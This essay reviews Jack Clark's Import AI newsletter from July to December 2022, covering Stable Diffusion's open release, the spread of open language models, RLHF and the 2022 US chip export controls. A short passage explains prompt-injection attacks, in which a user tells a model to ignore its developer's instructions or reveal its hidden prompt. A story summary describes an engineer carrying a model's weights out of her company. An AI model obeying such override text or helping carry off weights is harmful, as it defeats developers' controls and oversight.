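# Import AI, July to December 2022: from Stable Diffusion to ChatGPT

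## Import AI and its author in 2022

*Import AI* is an email newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy. Jack Clark, a former technology reporter and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written it since 2016. Issues 296 to 312 ran from July to mid-December 2022. In August, Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download. In October, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and on November 30 OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Clark wrote as these events unfolded, while working for a company with a stake in many of them.

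### The author and the newsletter

On the newsletter's subscription page, Clark describes himself, half in jest, as formerly the world's only distributed systems reporter, at The Register, and then its only neural network reporter, at Bloomberg. His Bloomberg editor recalls in Entrepreneur that Clark kept pushing to cover AI in 2015, when very few people thought about it. When Clark said in 2016 that he was leaving for OpenAI, the editor told him it was a terrible idea. Clark became OpenAI's policy director and stayed until 2020, then founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff.

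The August 2025 version of the Wikipedia article *Jack Clark (AI policy expert)* describes him as Anthropic's head of policy. It also lists him as co-chair of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on progress in the field, and of a working group on classifying AI systems at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In spring 2026, he described himself on his own page only as a co-founder.

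The newsletter is weekly in principle, but Clark published seventeen issues between July and mid-December 2022, skipping about one week in four. The only available readership figure, "more than ten thousand experts", comes from the newsletter's own blurb, which the online reading list *Newsletters* reproduces without a date. The blurb mentions Anthropic, so Clark wrote it in 2021 or later. In 2022 he posted the issues on his personal website. By March 2023 he was publishing through Substack, a newsletter platform, as he told readers in *Import AI 320*. He was still writing the newsletter in 2026, when he described in *Import AI 457* a computer virus, some twenty years old, designed to corrupt high-precision calculations.

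### How an issue is built

Most issues have between four and seven news items and end with a very short science fiction story, usually labelled "Tech Tales". *Import AI 299* had five items: faster training software from the chip maker Nvidia, a paper from OpenAI, code-writing models from Google and from Huawei, and a large language model from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

An item from the previous issue, number 298, is typical. It opens with the headline "Now that models can imitate people, what do we do?" and a one-line joke about funhouse mirrors. Clark then summarises a paper by researchers at the University of Toronto, Cornell University and Microsoft Research on what they call mimetic models. A mimetic model learns from one person's data and predicts how that person would act in new situations. Someone could use one to answer their email, or to rehearse a debate against a copy of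 their opponent. The researchers distinguish the target whom the model imitates, the creator who builds it, the operator who uses it, and the interactor who deals with it or sees what it produces. One person can have several of these roles. For example, someone who uses a model of themselves to answer email is both target and operator, and their unsuspecting correspondent is the interactor.

A paragraph headed "Why this matters" follows the summary and gives Clark's own view. He reasons that language models can approximate whatever data they learn from, so they will in time represent individual people closely, and he doubts that the world is ready for digital clones. The item ends with a link to the paper.

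The story at the end of issue 298, "The Immemorial Now", returns to the same idea. A grieving narrator can no longer remember a dead woman's voice. The narrator takes a friend's advice and uploads old videos and anecdotes to a "resurrection machine", puts on a pair of glasses, and finds her there, smiling. Clark lists his inspirations under each story, and the list for this one includes mimetic models. Unlike the news item, the story shows why a sensible person might want such a model.

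Clark quotes heavily from papers and company blogs in his summaries. His own judgement appears mainly in the "Why this matters" paragraphs, which are rarely longer than a few sentences, and in the stories.

### The vocabulary

Clark assumes his readers know a few terms. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which it learns in training, and anyone with the file of weights can run and alter the model. A parameter is one of those numbers. Google's code-completion model in issue 299 had half a billion parameters, and Tsinghua's GLM-130B had 130 billion. A token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. Clark reported in *Import AI 304* that another Tsinghua team had trained a 13-billion-parameter code-writing model on 850 billion tokens.

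Compute means the calculation used to train or run a model, and also the hardware that supplies it. Training GLM-130B took about 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which a local start-up donated. With Nvidia's new software, 1,024 A100s could train a model of 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, in 24 days, ten fewer than before.

In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights. The alternative is API access, where customers send requests to the owner's servers and the owner can filter or refuse them. In *Import AI 303*, Clark discussed such a filter in an image generator from the Chinese company Baidu, which would not draw Tiananmen Square. He wrote that Westerners called this censorship, though the Chinese government probably saw it as a safety measure, and that Western products blocked other subjects in much the same way. The owner's control is also incomplete. The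 same issue describes "prompt injection" attacks, in which a user tells the model to ignore the developer's instructions. The model receives both sets of instructions as a single text, and sometimes obeys the user or reveals the developer's hidden text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Clark had followed the technique for years. In *Import AI #62*, written while he still worked at OpenAI, he explained it as a way of teaching a system what users want when nobody can write the goal down. In October 2022, in *Import AI 305*, he noted free software from the research collective CarperAI that let anyone apply reinforcement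 learning to models of up to 20 billion parameters. Two weeks later, in *Import AI 307*, Clark (2022) compared models trained with RLHF to a machine gun and models trained without it to a pistol.

Two other terms are Clark's own. "Reality collapse" means the loss of a shared picture of the world as people generate their own media. In issue 304, he applied it to Facebook's Make-A-Video, which turned a line of text into a short film. "Capability overhang" means abilities that a model already has but nobody has yet drawn out. He returned to this idea often that autumn.

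The experiments he cited for an overhang differ in how well they support it. In *Import AI 306*, Clark (2022) described Mind's Eye, a Google method for answering physics questions. A language model passes the question to a second model, which writes it as code. A physics simulator runs the code, and the result goes back into the first model's prompt as text. Accuracy for PaLM, Google's largest language model, rose from 39.4% to 92.5%. But the simulator does the physics, so the result is weak evidence that PaLM had the ability all along.

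*Import AI 308* (2022), which Clark published at the end of October, describes a better case. Google's researchers had PaLM write out reasoned answers to a set of questions, kept those in which the model showed high confidence, and trained it further on them. With no outside source of answers, PaLM set new records on four of six reasoning benchmarks. In November, Clark (2022) added a list in *Import AI 310* of 137 abilities, compiled by the researcher Jason Wei, that appear only once models reach a certain size. Clark pointed out that people knew of these abilities because they had built tests for them, and asked how many others had gone untested.

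### Clark's interests

Anthropic was building large language models, so Clark was often writing about competitors. He told readers that he wrote the issue 307 item on Stability AI's $101 million funding round from a couch at the company's own party. In the same issue he warned that CarperAI's plan to release an RLHF model openly would increase misuse as well as help researchers, and he named Anthropic and OpenAI as the "proprietary labs" that kept such models to themselves. He did not mention there that he had co-founded Anthropic. His warning may be sound, but it also suits the interests of a lab that keeps its models private.

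His sympathies did not always follow the interests of his employer, though. Anthropic was one of a few groups with big central computers, and Clark (2022), in *Import AI 311*, greeted with some excitement a model that the start-up Together had trained on scattered chips over slow internet links. He called the model, GPT-JT, an attack on "the political economy of AI", by which he meant the dominance of such groups.

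OpenAI was a special case because it was both Clark's former employer and a rival. In a later issue, partly preserved as an extract beneath issue 304, Clark told readers that he rarely covered its releases, and the first reason he gave was that he used to work there. He named one recent exception, the speech recognition model Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022. Even so, issue 299 has an item on OpenAI's method for teaching language models to fill a gap in the middle of a text, and issues 298 and 308 mention its image generator DALL-E 2, both times citing critics of the model.

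Clark also covered public policy while trying to influence it. In September, Clark (2022) announced in *Import AI 302* that he would spend nearly two weeks in Washington and offered to meet subscribers for a beer or a walk. In December, after some days in Brussels, Clark (2022) called in *Import AI 312* for early work on negligence or liability standards for developers of "super-intelligent AI systems". These standards would apply to Anthropic if it ever built such a system. Clark (2022) was scathing about his own trade in a Twitter thread of 6 August, writing that a surprisingly large share of AI policy work at big technology companies consists of getting governments to look away from some area of technical progress.

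Clark disclosed these ties unevenly. In issue 297, on a $71,000 competition for tools to audit AI systems, he mentioned twice that he was an organiser. In issue 298 he replied to Bharath Ramsundar, a researcher who thought that money for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) would do more good in American chip factories. Clark objected that the two have different funders, so cutting one would not fund the other. He said he worked on "AI capabilities, policy, and alignment" but did not name Anthropic, even though it was a safety company with FTX money behind it. He made his plainest disclosure the following March, in issue 320, when he wrote that he worked at a company that influences how soon advanced AI arrives, wrote about that timing in his newsletter, and gave policy advice on it through several bodies.

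Clark was more frank in his fiction. The story in issue 302 follows an engineer at a secretive AI company whose managers keep telling staff that they are saving the world. She confides in the company's newest model, comes to trust it, and carries its weights out of the building on a USB stick. One of the inspirations Clark listed was the tendency of organisations building transformative technology to become cults.

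### The issues, July to December 2022

Issue 296 appears to be the first issue from July, because it covers a set of translation models that Facebook announced on July 6, while issue 295 covers a DeepMind system from May. The dates below for issues 296 to 299 are inferred from their contents. The table omits issues 300 and 301, from late August and early September, and issue 309, from November.

| Issue | Date | Main subjects |
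|---|---|---|
| 296 | July | Chatbot imitating a dead judge; AI-designed circuits at Nvidia; Facebook translation models; prize for tasks that larger models do worse |
| 297 | July | Facebook's Make-A-Scene; object detection on Ukrainian drones; AI audit prize; Chinese cameras in Myanmar |
| 298 | About the end of July | DALL-E 2 and artists; alignment funding; mimetic models; British regulation |
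| 299 | August | GLM-130B; code models at Google and Huawei; Nvidia training software |
| 302 | 12 September | Google audio model; programmers' speed with GitHub Copilot; robot simulation |
| 303 | 19 September | Prompt injection; the start-up Adept; Baidu's filtered image model; cheaper 8-bit training |
| 304 | 3 October | Make-A-Video; Whisper; a congresswoman's letter on Stable Diffusion; cost of a GPT-3-class model |
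| 305 | 11 October | GPT-3 simulating survey respondents; deepfakes; AI-discovered matrix multiplication; White House AI Bill of Rights |
| 306 | 17 October | Mind's Eye; question-answering and video tests; AI at the board game Diplomacy |
| 307 | 25 October | Chip export controls; planned lawsuit over Copilot; Stability AI's funding; CarperAI |
| 308 | 31 October | DALL-E 2's errors; self-improving language models; openly licensed code dataset |
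| 310 | 28 November | Emergent abilities; art site DeviantArt's generator; how AlphaZero learns chess; Facebook's Diplomacy negotiator, CICERO |
| 311 | 5 December | GPT-JT; Stable Diffusion on Apple chips; funding for the weapons company Anduril |
| 312 | 13 December | Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers; Amazon's stock control; Chinese AI security contest |

### Where matters stood in July

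In July 2022, the best-known image generators belonged to large companies that did not release the models' weights. OpenAI had just begun charging for DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions and ran on OpenAI's own servers with content filters. Google had a rival called Imagen, and Facebook was demonstrating Make-A-Scene, which took a rough sketch along with the text.

The artist and game developer David OReilly called DALL-E 2 a scam because a technology company was profiting from a century of human effort. In issue 298, Clark compared this to early complaints about collage and musical sampling. He suspected that much of the anger was about ownership, and that people would react quite differently if the same model were a free public service. The sampling comparison supports OReilly as much as it supports Clark, since musicians now generally need a licence for the records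 they sample.

Companies were already imitating individuals to get attention. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, had set up a website where visitors could question a simulated Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late US Supreme Court justice. Clark thought the site preyed on credulity and disrespected the dead. He asked the bot whether AI companies should resurrect people for marketing schemes, and it answered no.

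Open language models were catching up with the ones OpenAI sold. GLM-130B, which Tsinghua published in August, outperformed both the original GPT-3 and the two main Western attempts to replicate it openly. Clark noted that the best language model anyone could download was now Chinese.

Governments had done little to bind any of these developers. Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence had just proposed a "light-touch" approach, with separate rules for separate uses instead of a general AI law. Existing regulators would be in charge and were encouraged to try guidance or voluntary measures first. The proposal defined an AI system by how far it adapts and how far it acts autonomously. Clark found this definition somewhat useful but thought officials had applied it badly by classing a text generator as highly autonomous. He thought most people would keep that label for a system that takes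 actions in some environment. He granted that regulation can weigh more on small firms than on large ones, which "simply lawyer up". Much of the danger that worried people at Anthropic was still hypothetical in 2022, and Clark was given pause by an instruction that regulators should attend to high-risk concerns and not to "hypothetical or low risks". He quoted it without further comment under the heading "Things that make you go 'hmmm'".

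In issue 297 he had described each image generator as a culture "in a bottle", reflecting its developer's choices about data and forbidden words. He predicted that many would eventually come out as commercial products or open source tools, and that the internet would then fill with rival versions of the culture. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion the following month.

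## Stable Diffusion and the spread of open models

Stability AI first gave Stable Diffusion's weights to academics who applied for them, then put them online for everyone on 22 August 2022. *Import AI 300* appeared that same day and covers only the release to academics. In it, Clark presented the model as a natural consequence of the limits that Google and OpenAI had placed on Imagen and DALL-E 2. He used the term "libertarian AI" for this pattern, in which a restriction on one model gives somebody a reason to build another without it, and added that the same thing happens in markets.

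Clark took the idea further in issue 303, prompted by Baidu's filtered image generator. He asked, without answering, how anyone can make models safe if people dislike filters so much that they build models without them.

The theory explains the model's popularity better than its origin. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues published the underlying method in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* in December 2021, some months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 and Google announced Imagen. They complained that only a small part of the field could attempt to train the strongest models of this type, because training could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single Nvidia V100, a chip older than the A100. They also released the weights of their own early models.

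### How the model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the software adds a random amount of noise to a picture and adjusts a network until it can predict that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove the noise a little at a time. Earlier models did this on every pixel, over 25 to 1,000 steps, which made them slow and expensive.

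Latent diffusion does the same work on a compressed copy. A separate network, the autoencoder, learns to squeeze a picture into a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and to rebuild the picture from it with little visible loss. Stable Diffusion shrinks height and width by a factor of eight. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, contains 786,432 numbers. Its latent is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. Training then minimises the average of

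‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y)‖²

where ε is the noise that the software added, zₜ is the latent with that noise in it, t is the noise level, y is the caption, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. The caption enters through a mechanism called cross-attention, which lets each part of the latent draw on the words that matter most to it.

When a user types a description, the software cleans up a random latent over perhaps 50 steps, then turns it into a full-size picture in a single pass. A home computer can manage this because the repeated steps don't process the full-size picture. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* put the memory needed at 6.9 gigabytes, which an ordinary gaming graphics card could supply. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, says that the model cannot draw legible text and struggles with requests such as a red cube on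 top of a blue sphere.

### What it cost and who built it

In issue 300, Clark was impressed by Stability AI's cluster of 4,000 A100s, since very few laboratories had even a thousand. But Stable Diffusion's model card lists only 256 A100s and 150,000 chip-hours, or a little over three weeks if they all ran together. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* reports the same figures from Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, who valued the computing at about $600,000. Mostaque guessed that DALL-E 2 had taken about a million chip-hours.

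In *Import AI 301*, Clark put the cost at less than $600,000 and found it "really crazy" that Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, had paid it himself. He reasoned that a motivated rich person could spend under a million dollars to gather some researchers and train a model that nearly everyone could use. The exact cost is uncertain, since Clark (2023) put it at around $300,000 the following May in *Import AI 328*, again on Mostaque's word. He also reported that the start-up Mosaic could by then train a comparable model for under $50,000.

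Both figures cover only the computing. The Decoder pointed out that research staff and data probably cost more, but other people had already supplied much of both. The training pictures came from LAION, a volunteer group that publishes huge sets of captioned images from the web, and the method came from a university.

The newsletter obscured this in issue 307, where Clark wrote only that Stability AI had built Stable Diffusion. Yet Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which he had linked to in August, names Esser, of the start-up Runway, and Rombach, of LMU Munich, as the leaders of the work. LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) credits the algorithm to the research group of Björn Ommer, a professor there, and says the model was trained on Stability AI's servers. Ommer acknowledged that the extra computing power and training examples had made the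 model one of the most powerful of its kind.

He was less gracious later, telling Forbes that, as far as he knew, Stability AI "did not even know about this thing when we created it". PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) reports the remark along with Mostaque's reply that the company had repeatedly named the Munich group and Runway as its partners. The launch announcement supports Mostaque's reply, though some of the company's press releases didn't mention the model's origins. So Clark's lesson about the motivated rich person needs qualifying, because Mostaque had a finished method and a free dataset to spend the money on.

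### The licence and the Eshoo letter

The public weights came with the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, adapted from one that the makers of the language model BLOOM had written. It permits commercial use but bans some uses. Clark mentioned violence, the sexualisation of children, fully automated decisions and medical advice. Willison (2022), a software developer who wrote about the model a week after its release, also noted false information and discrimination. In issue 301, Clark asked how anyone would "bring the hammer down" on a person who broke the terms.

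Stability AI had no obvious way to do so. Someone running the model at home sends nothing to the developer, so the developer never learns of a breach. Stability AI's release post made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The software included a classifier that removed unwanted images, but users could adjust its settings. The Decoder noted that Stability AI's paid web version blocked sexual and violent prompts, while the downloaded version ran without restrictions.

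In late September Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy about what she called the unsafe release of Stable Diffusion. She asked them to use any powers they had, including export controls, against models like it. She reported that people had posted generated photographs of badly beaten Asian women in chat rooms, and that users of the message board 4chan were sharing generated pornography, some of it depicting real people. She thought others had probably made sexual images of children, but cited no case, and conceded that nobody could know the extent of the abuse because the model ran on private machines.

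In issue 304, Clark described Eshoo's request fairly but left out two parts of her letter. One was a message from Mostaque telling users to make offensive pictures on their own hardware once the model was out, which weakens any claim that the company did not foresee misuse. The other was her support for wider access to AI through a national research cloud, and leaving it out makes her look more hostile to openness than she was.

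Clark was alarmed by the "culture war" he saw forming between people who wanted to release models slowly through controlled APIs and people who wanted to publish the weights. He thought both sides had reasonable safety arguments, since control limits the harms a developer can foresee, and open release may protect the public by getting people used to the technology. He feared that as the stakes rose, each side would attract more money.

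The Foundation for American Innovation soon criticized Eshoo in *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), published on 10 October. Mostaque (2023) later submitted *The Importance of Open Models for Transparency, Competition, and Resilience in AI* to Congress, making Stability AI's case on the three grounds in its title.

There is good evidence for the benefits of open release. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022), a study of bias in image generators, concentrated on Stable Diffusion because all its parts were open to inspection. People also built the model into Photoshop and used it for visual effects. Independent researchers trained a strong image classifier on the Stability AI cluster and, as Clark reported in issue 303, published the practical know-how that labs usually keep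 private. These benefits are easier to count than the harms, which mostly happen out of sight.

In November Stability AI released version 2.0, which made nudity, celebrities and the styles of particular artists harder to generate. Mostaque explained that the company had to prevent either pictures of children or pornography, because a model that could produce both was a recipe for disaster (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*). Users accused the company of censorship. Anyone who preferred the August version could keep using it, which fits Clark's idea of "libertarian AI".

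### A company that gives away its product

In October Stability AI announced that it had raised $101 million and that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded and licensed the model. Clark joked in his heading that this was a lot of capital for "a company commoditizing itself". He described the plan as giving away the weights and selling services built on them, and advised readers to watch how it went.

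Eshoo had cited press reports that the company released the model to raise money. According to a lawsuit by co-founder Cyrus Hodes, reported by Fortune (2023), the funding round took place in August 2022, the month of the release, and the company was valued at $1 billion. The timing is consistent with Eshoo's charge but does not establish a motive.

In December, Apple published software that made Stable Diffusion run much faster on Apple chips. Clark wrote in issue 311 that the world's most valuable company had tacitly adopted the model, and that publishing weights might lead other giants to assign their engineers to similar work. He imagined someone idly making pictures on a laptop in the back of a cab with no signal. The example shows what open release offers users, but it also hints at a problem with Stability AI's business plan, since such a user pays the company nothing.

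### Language models follow

By October, a language model of GPT-3's quality cost about as much to train as Stable Diffusion had. In issue 304, Clark concluded that many more large language models would soon be free to download, as had happened with image models.

The best open language model available was still GLM-130B from Tsinghua University, which had unusual licence terms. According to Clark, applicants for the weights had to promise not to do anything that might "undermine China's national security and national unity". Chinese law governed the licence, and disputes would go to a court in Beijing's Haidian District. Clark, who often wrote about AI and geopolitics, remarked that wording like this showed the connection without his having to argue for it.

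BLOOM was the most ambitious Western attempt. The start-up Hugging Face initially led the project, and more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for it. A French public grant paid for the computing. The model had 176 billion parameters, and its training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training took three and a half months on 384 A100s, or about 1.08 million chip-hours, seven times as many as Stable Diffusion used.

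In *Import AI 309*, Clark admired the collaboration behind BLOOM but criticized the model. BLOOM's makers had compared it mainly with OPT, Facebook's copy of GPT-3, and Clark thought this flattered BLOOM because he considered OPT a poor model. At writing code, BLOOM did about as well as an open model with 20 billion parameters, and far worse than OpenAI's Codex. He suspected that a committee had chosen the training text more for ethics and coverage than for performance. BLOOM is therefore evidence that computing power alone does not determine a model's quality.

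The same issue cites figures from the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field. Open versions of GPT-3 took about 14 months to appear and open versions of DALL-E about 15, while open versions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took 35. These figures measure the time until a similar system was released, not necessarily one that was as good. Clark himself said that OPT, which was meant to copy GPT-3, did not match it.

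### Reality collapse and the stereotype study

Clark introduced "reality collapse" in issue 304, in his item on Facebook's Make-A-Video. The system did not need a large collection of captioned videos. Facebook trained one network on 2.3 billion captioned pictures, added layers that learned movement from uncaptioned footage, and used further networks to fill in frames and enlarge the result from 64 by 64 pixels to 768 by 768. Clark expected larger networks and more data to produce longer and more varied films. He wrote that before long everyone could generate a private world in text, video and music, as specific as they liked, and that everyone would lose some of their connection to a shared reality as society broke up into "choose-your-own adventure islands".

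Stability AI's usage figures already showed some sign of the appetite Clark described. The company reported that its roughly 10,000 test users were making 1.7 million images a day, or about 170 each. But people who make many images may still watch the same news as their neighbours, and Clark offered no evidence for the other half of his claim, that people would lose common ground.

The bias study suggests that, if anything, millions of people using the same model may end up with private worlds that look rather alike. Bianchi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion plain prompts, such as a photo of the face of a software developer, and generated 100 images for each. An automatic classifier labelled 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% in American labour statistics. Every flight attendant was shown as a woman, although women hold only a slight majority of those jobs. A prompt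 for a happy couple produced only couples who looked heterosexual, and a prompt for a front door produced North American-looking doors. Correcting the prompt often failed, and the model could still depict poverty when the prompt contained the word "wealthy". The safeguards that OpenAI had added to DALL-E did not solve the problem either.

Clark told readers that the models showed sharper biases than the data used to train them. For occupations, the study compared the generated pictures with the American workforce, not with the training data. Photographs on the web may be more lopsided than the workforce, so some of the distortion could come from the data rather than from amplification by the model.

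His forecast does not depend on that point. He expected endless political fights over which biases were correct, and as many kinds of model as there are ideologies. He also thought companies would make a single model "shapeshift" to suit each market. Baidu's generator, which blocked requests for Tiananmen Square, already showed how a model could be fitted to one country's politics.

### The record since 2022

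Stability AI nearly failed. Rombach and two co-authors of the original paper left in March 2024 (PetaPixel, *Stability AI, Makers of Stable Diffusion, Could Be in Huge Trouble*, 2024), and Mostaque left too. The company had unpaid cloud computing bills, according to Palazzolo's *Stability AI in Talks to Raise Money From Group Including Sean Parker*. In June, investors put in about $80 million and Prem Akkaraju became chief executive, according to Reuters' *Cash-strapped Stability AI raises $80 million with new CEO and board* (2024). In December, Akkaraju said the debts were gone and business was growing by triple digits, but he would not disclose the revenue (Hays, *Stability AI’s new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*, 2024).

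The company now sells creative tools to professionals in music, games and film. Stability AI (2026) announced another $76 million in August from investors including the music companies of Sony, Universal and Warner. It still publishes weights, most recently for a family of music models trained only on licensed recordings. Clark's joke about a company commoditising itself was good, but the complaints about Mostaque's management make Stability AI an imperfect test of the business plan.

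His forecast about language models came true. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its general index of ability. The size of the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months for the same skills. The top open model on that measure was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai developed in the same line as GLM-130B.

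Clark's doubts about the licence also look sound, since a licence does not stop someone who is willing to break it. Stability AI itself began changing what its models could produce, first with version 2.0 and then with licensed training data. As Semafor pointed out, people can still remove other developers' safeguards once the weights are public.

The US government eventually used export controls on AI models, as Eshoo had asked, but against closed ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, Clark's company, to suspend foreigners' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone within hours, according to a letter from Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) called the order a significant new use of export law.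 American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes a bipartisan bill that would give the department explicit authority over exports of certain AI systems.

Anthropic could comply so quickly because the models ran on servers it controlled. Nobody could have recalled Stable Diffusion from the 200,000 developers who had it by October 2022. Clark's "libertarian AI" argument also applies to this episode. According to CyberScoop, senators complained that the share price of a blacklisted Chinese laboratory nearly doubled while the controls on Anthropic were in force, and that Hugging Face "had to" rely on a Chinese open model when it suffered a security breach. An eighteen-day change in a share price is weak evidence, but anyone who loses access to a closed model can now turn to an open one that is only months behind.

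## Chip export controls and the cost of training

In issue 301, which also told readers where to download Stable Diffusion, *Import AI* reported that American officials had stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that, effective immediately, it needed a licence to export the A100, the H100 or any future chip of equal or greater power to China or Hong Kong. Nvidia disclosed the order five days later in a filing, which Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* quotes.

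Clark called this a ban, and it nearly was one for Chinese customers. But the government let Nvidia keep developing the H100 in China and handle orders through Hong Kong for another year, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). Nvidia still warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, as McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*.

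Clark saw three bets by some people in the US government behind the order. The first was that chips for training AI mattered too much to sell freely to a rival. The second was that American chips were well ahead of Chinese ones, since withholding them would achieve little if China could make equally good chips itself. The third, which Clark put more tentatively, was that AI's powerful abilities were still to come, so it made little sense to sell the means of reaching them to a country with which tension was growing.

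The case for the controls depends mostly on the bet on AI. If AI had been close to its limits in 2022, the case for withholding the A100 would have rested mainly on older uses of fast computers, such as weapons design. Clark left out a fourth bet, that China would not respond to the loss of imports by building up its own chip industry. Critics of the policy soon focused on that bet.

### The October rule

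On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and watch its citizens. The rule applied to any company's chips, including those made abroad with American software or machinery. Sellers could apply for a licence but should expect a refusal.

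A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

The A100 narrowly met both limits, which officials appear to have set with this chip in mind. It can perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a product of 624 × 8 = 4,992. With 16-bit numbers it performs half as many operations, so the product is the same. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

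Nvidia could comply with the new rule by changing only one of the two numbers. By early November, Chinese computer sellers were advertising Nvidia's A800 chip, the first reported American processor made to fit the rule, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). eeNews Europe found a specification with a Chinese distributor that appeared to match the A100's, except that the links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia said nobody could reprogram the chip to exceed the limit. It also said production had begun in the third quarter, so it had started work on the chip before the rule came out or very soon after.

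A large model does not fit on one chip, so hundreds or thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results over the links between them. By restricting only chips with fast links, the government could limit data centres and still let China buy powerful chips for games consoles. But an A800 calculated as fast as an A100 and lost time only when waiting for data from other chips.

The rest of the rule dealt with supercomputers, factories and people. The law firm Covington set out the details in a client alert:

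- **Supercomputers:** exporters needed a licence for chips and other controlled items bound for a Chinese supercomputer. The rule defined one as a system capable of 100 quadrillion operations a second with 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet.
- **Factories:** they needed a licence for anything under US export jurisdiction that was going to a Chinese plant making advanced chips. For processors, this meant a manufacturing process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below. There were separate limits for two kinds of memory chip.
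- **US persons:** American citizens, permanent residents, companies and anyone in the United States needed a licence to help such a plant, even when the equipment had no American content.

The restriction on people mattered because chipmaking machines need constant support from their suppliers. A factory that already owned American machines could lose the engineers who kept them running.

### Allen and the critics

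Clark did not mention the rule in issue 305, published four days after it, or in issue 306 the following week. Issue 305 did cover the White House's AI Bill of Rights, which he described as lacking broad enforcement. He opened issue 307, on 25 October, with the chip controls but gave them only one paragraph. He described them as "designed to destroy China's burgeoning chip industry" and told readers to expect a response from Beijing. He recommended an analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, as the best thing to read on the subject. He did not give the rule's thresholds or mention its restriction on US persons.

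Allen used equally strong language in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, describing a policy of strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". But he also described the targets as limited. The rule mostly spared older kinds of chip, which still go into washing machines, cars and aircraft and made up the great bulk of Chinese production. China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity had risen from 9% in 2011 to 16% in 2021. Clark's verdict therefore fits the advanced end of the industry better than the industry as a whole.

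Allen wrote partly to answer critics who called the September restrictions self-defeating. As he summarised their argument, Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's products were better, and could not improve without customers. One estimate gave Nvidia 95% of AI chip sales in China. Much of its hold on customers came from CUDA, the software programmers use to run their work on its chips, because switching from Nvidia meant solving many hard problems again. The critics argued that by forcing Chinese companies to switch, the United States would give Chinese chip designers the sales they needed.

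Allen accepted this reasoning but thought it applied only to a ban on selling chips. The October rule also restricted chipmaking. Chinese designers of high-end chips could no longer have them made abroad, Chinese factories could not buy advanced American machinery, and Chinese toolmakers could not buy American parts for their own machines. Nvidia's lost customers would then have no alternative supplier. The government also meant to keep the performance limit fixed, so China would fall further behind as chips improved elsewhere.

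Their disagreement is about how long the barrier to chipmaking would hold. Allen had good reason to think it was high, because China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel. But the critics' argument required only that China make chips good enough for customers who could not buy anything better, not that it match Nvidia. Three years later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was still making their case, arguing that the controls encouraged Chinese rivals and shut American companies out of the market (Fortune (2025)). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he may still be right.

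Allen also listed weaknesses in the policy. Chinese companies had been stockpiling machinery. Their subsidiaries in other countries could still buy the restricted chips, and he imagined them ordering 10% more than they needed and smuggling the surplus into China. Other countries that made important equipment had not yet joined in. The Bureau also had far too little money to enforce the controls.

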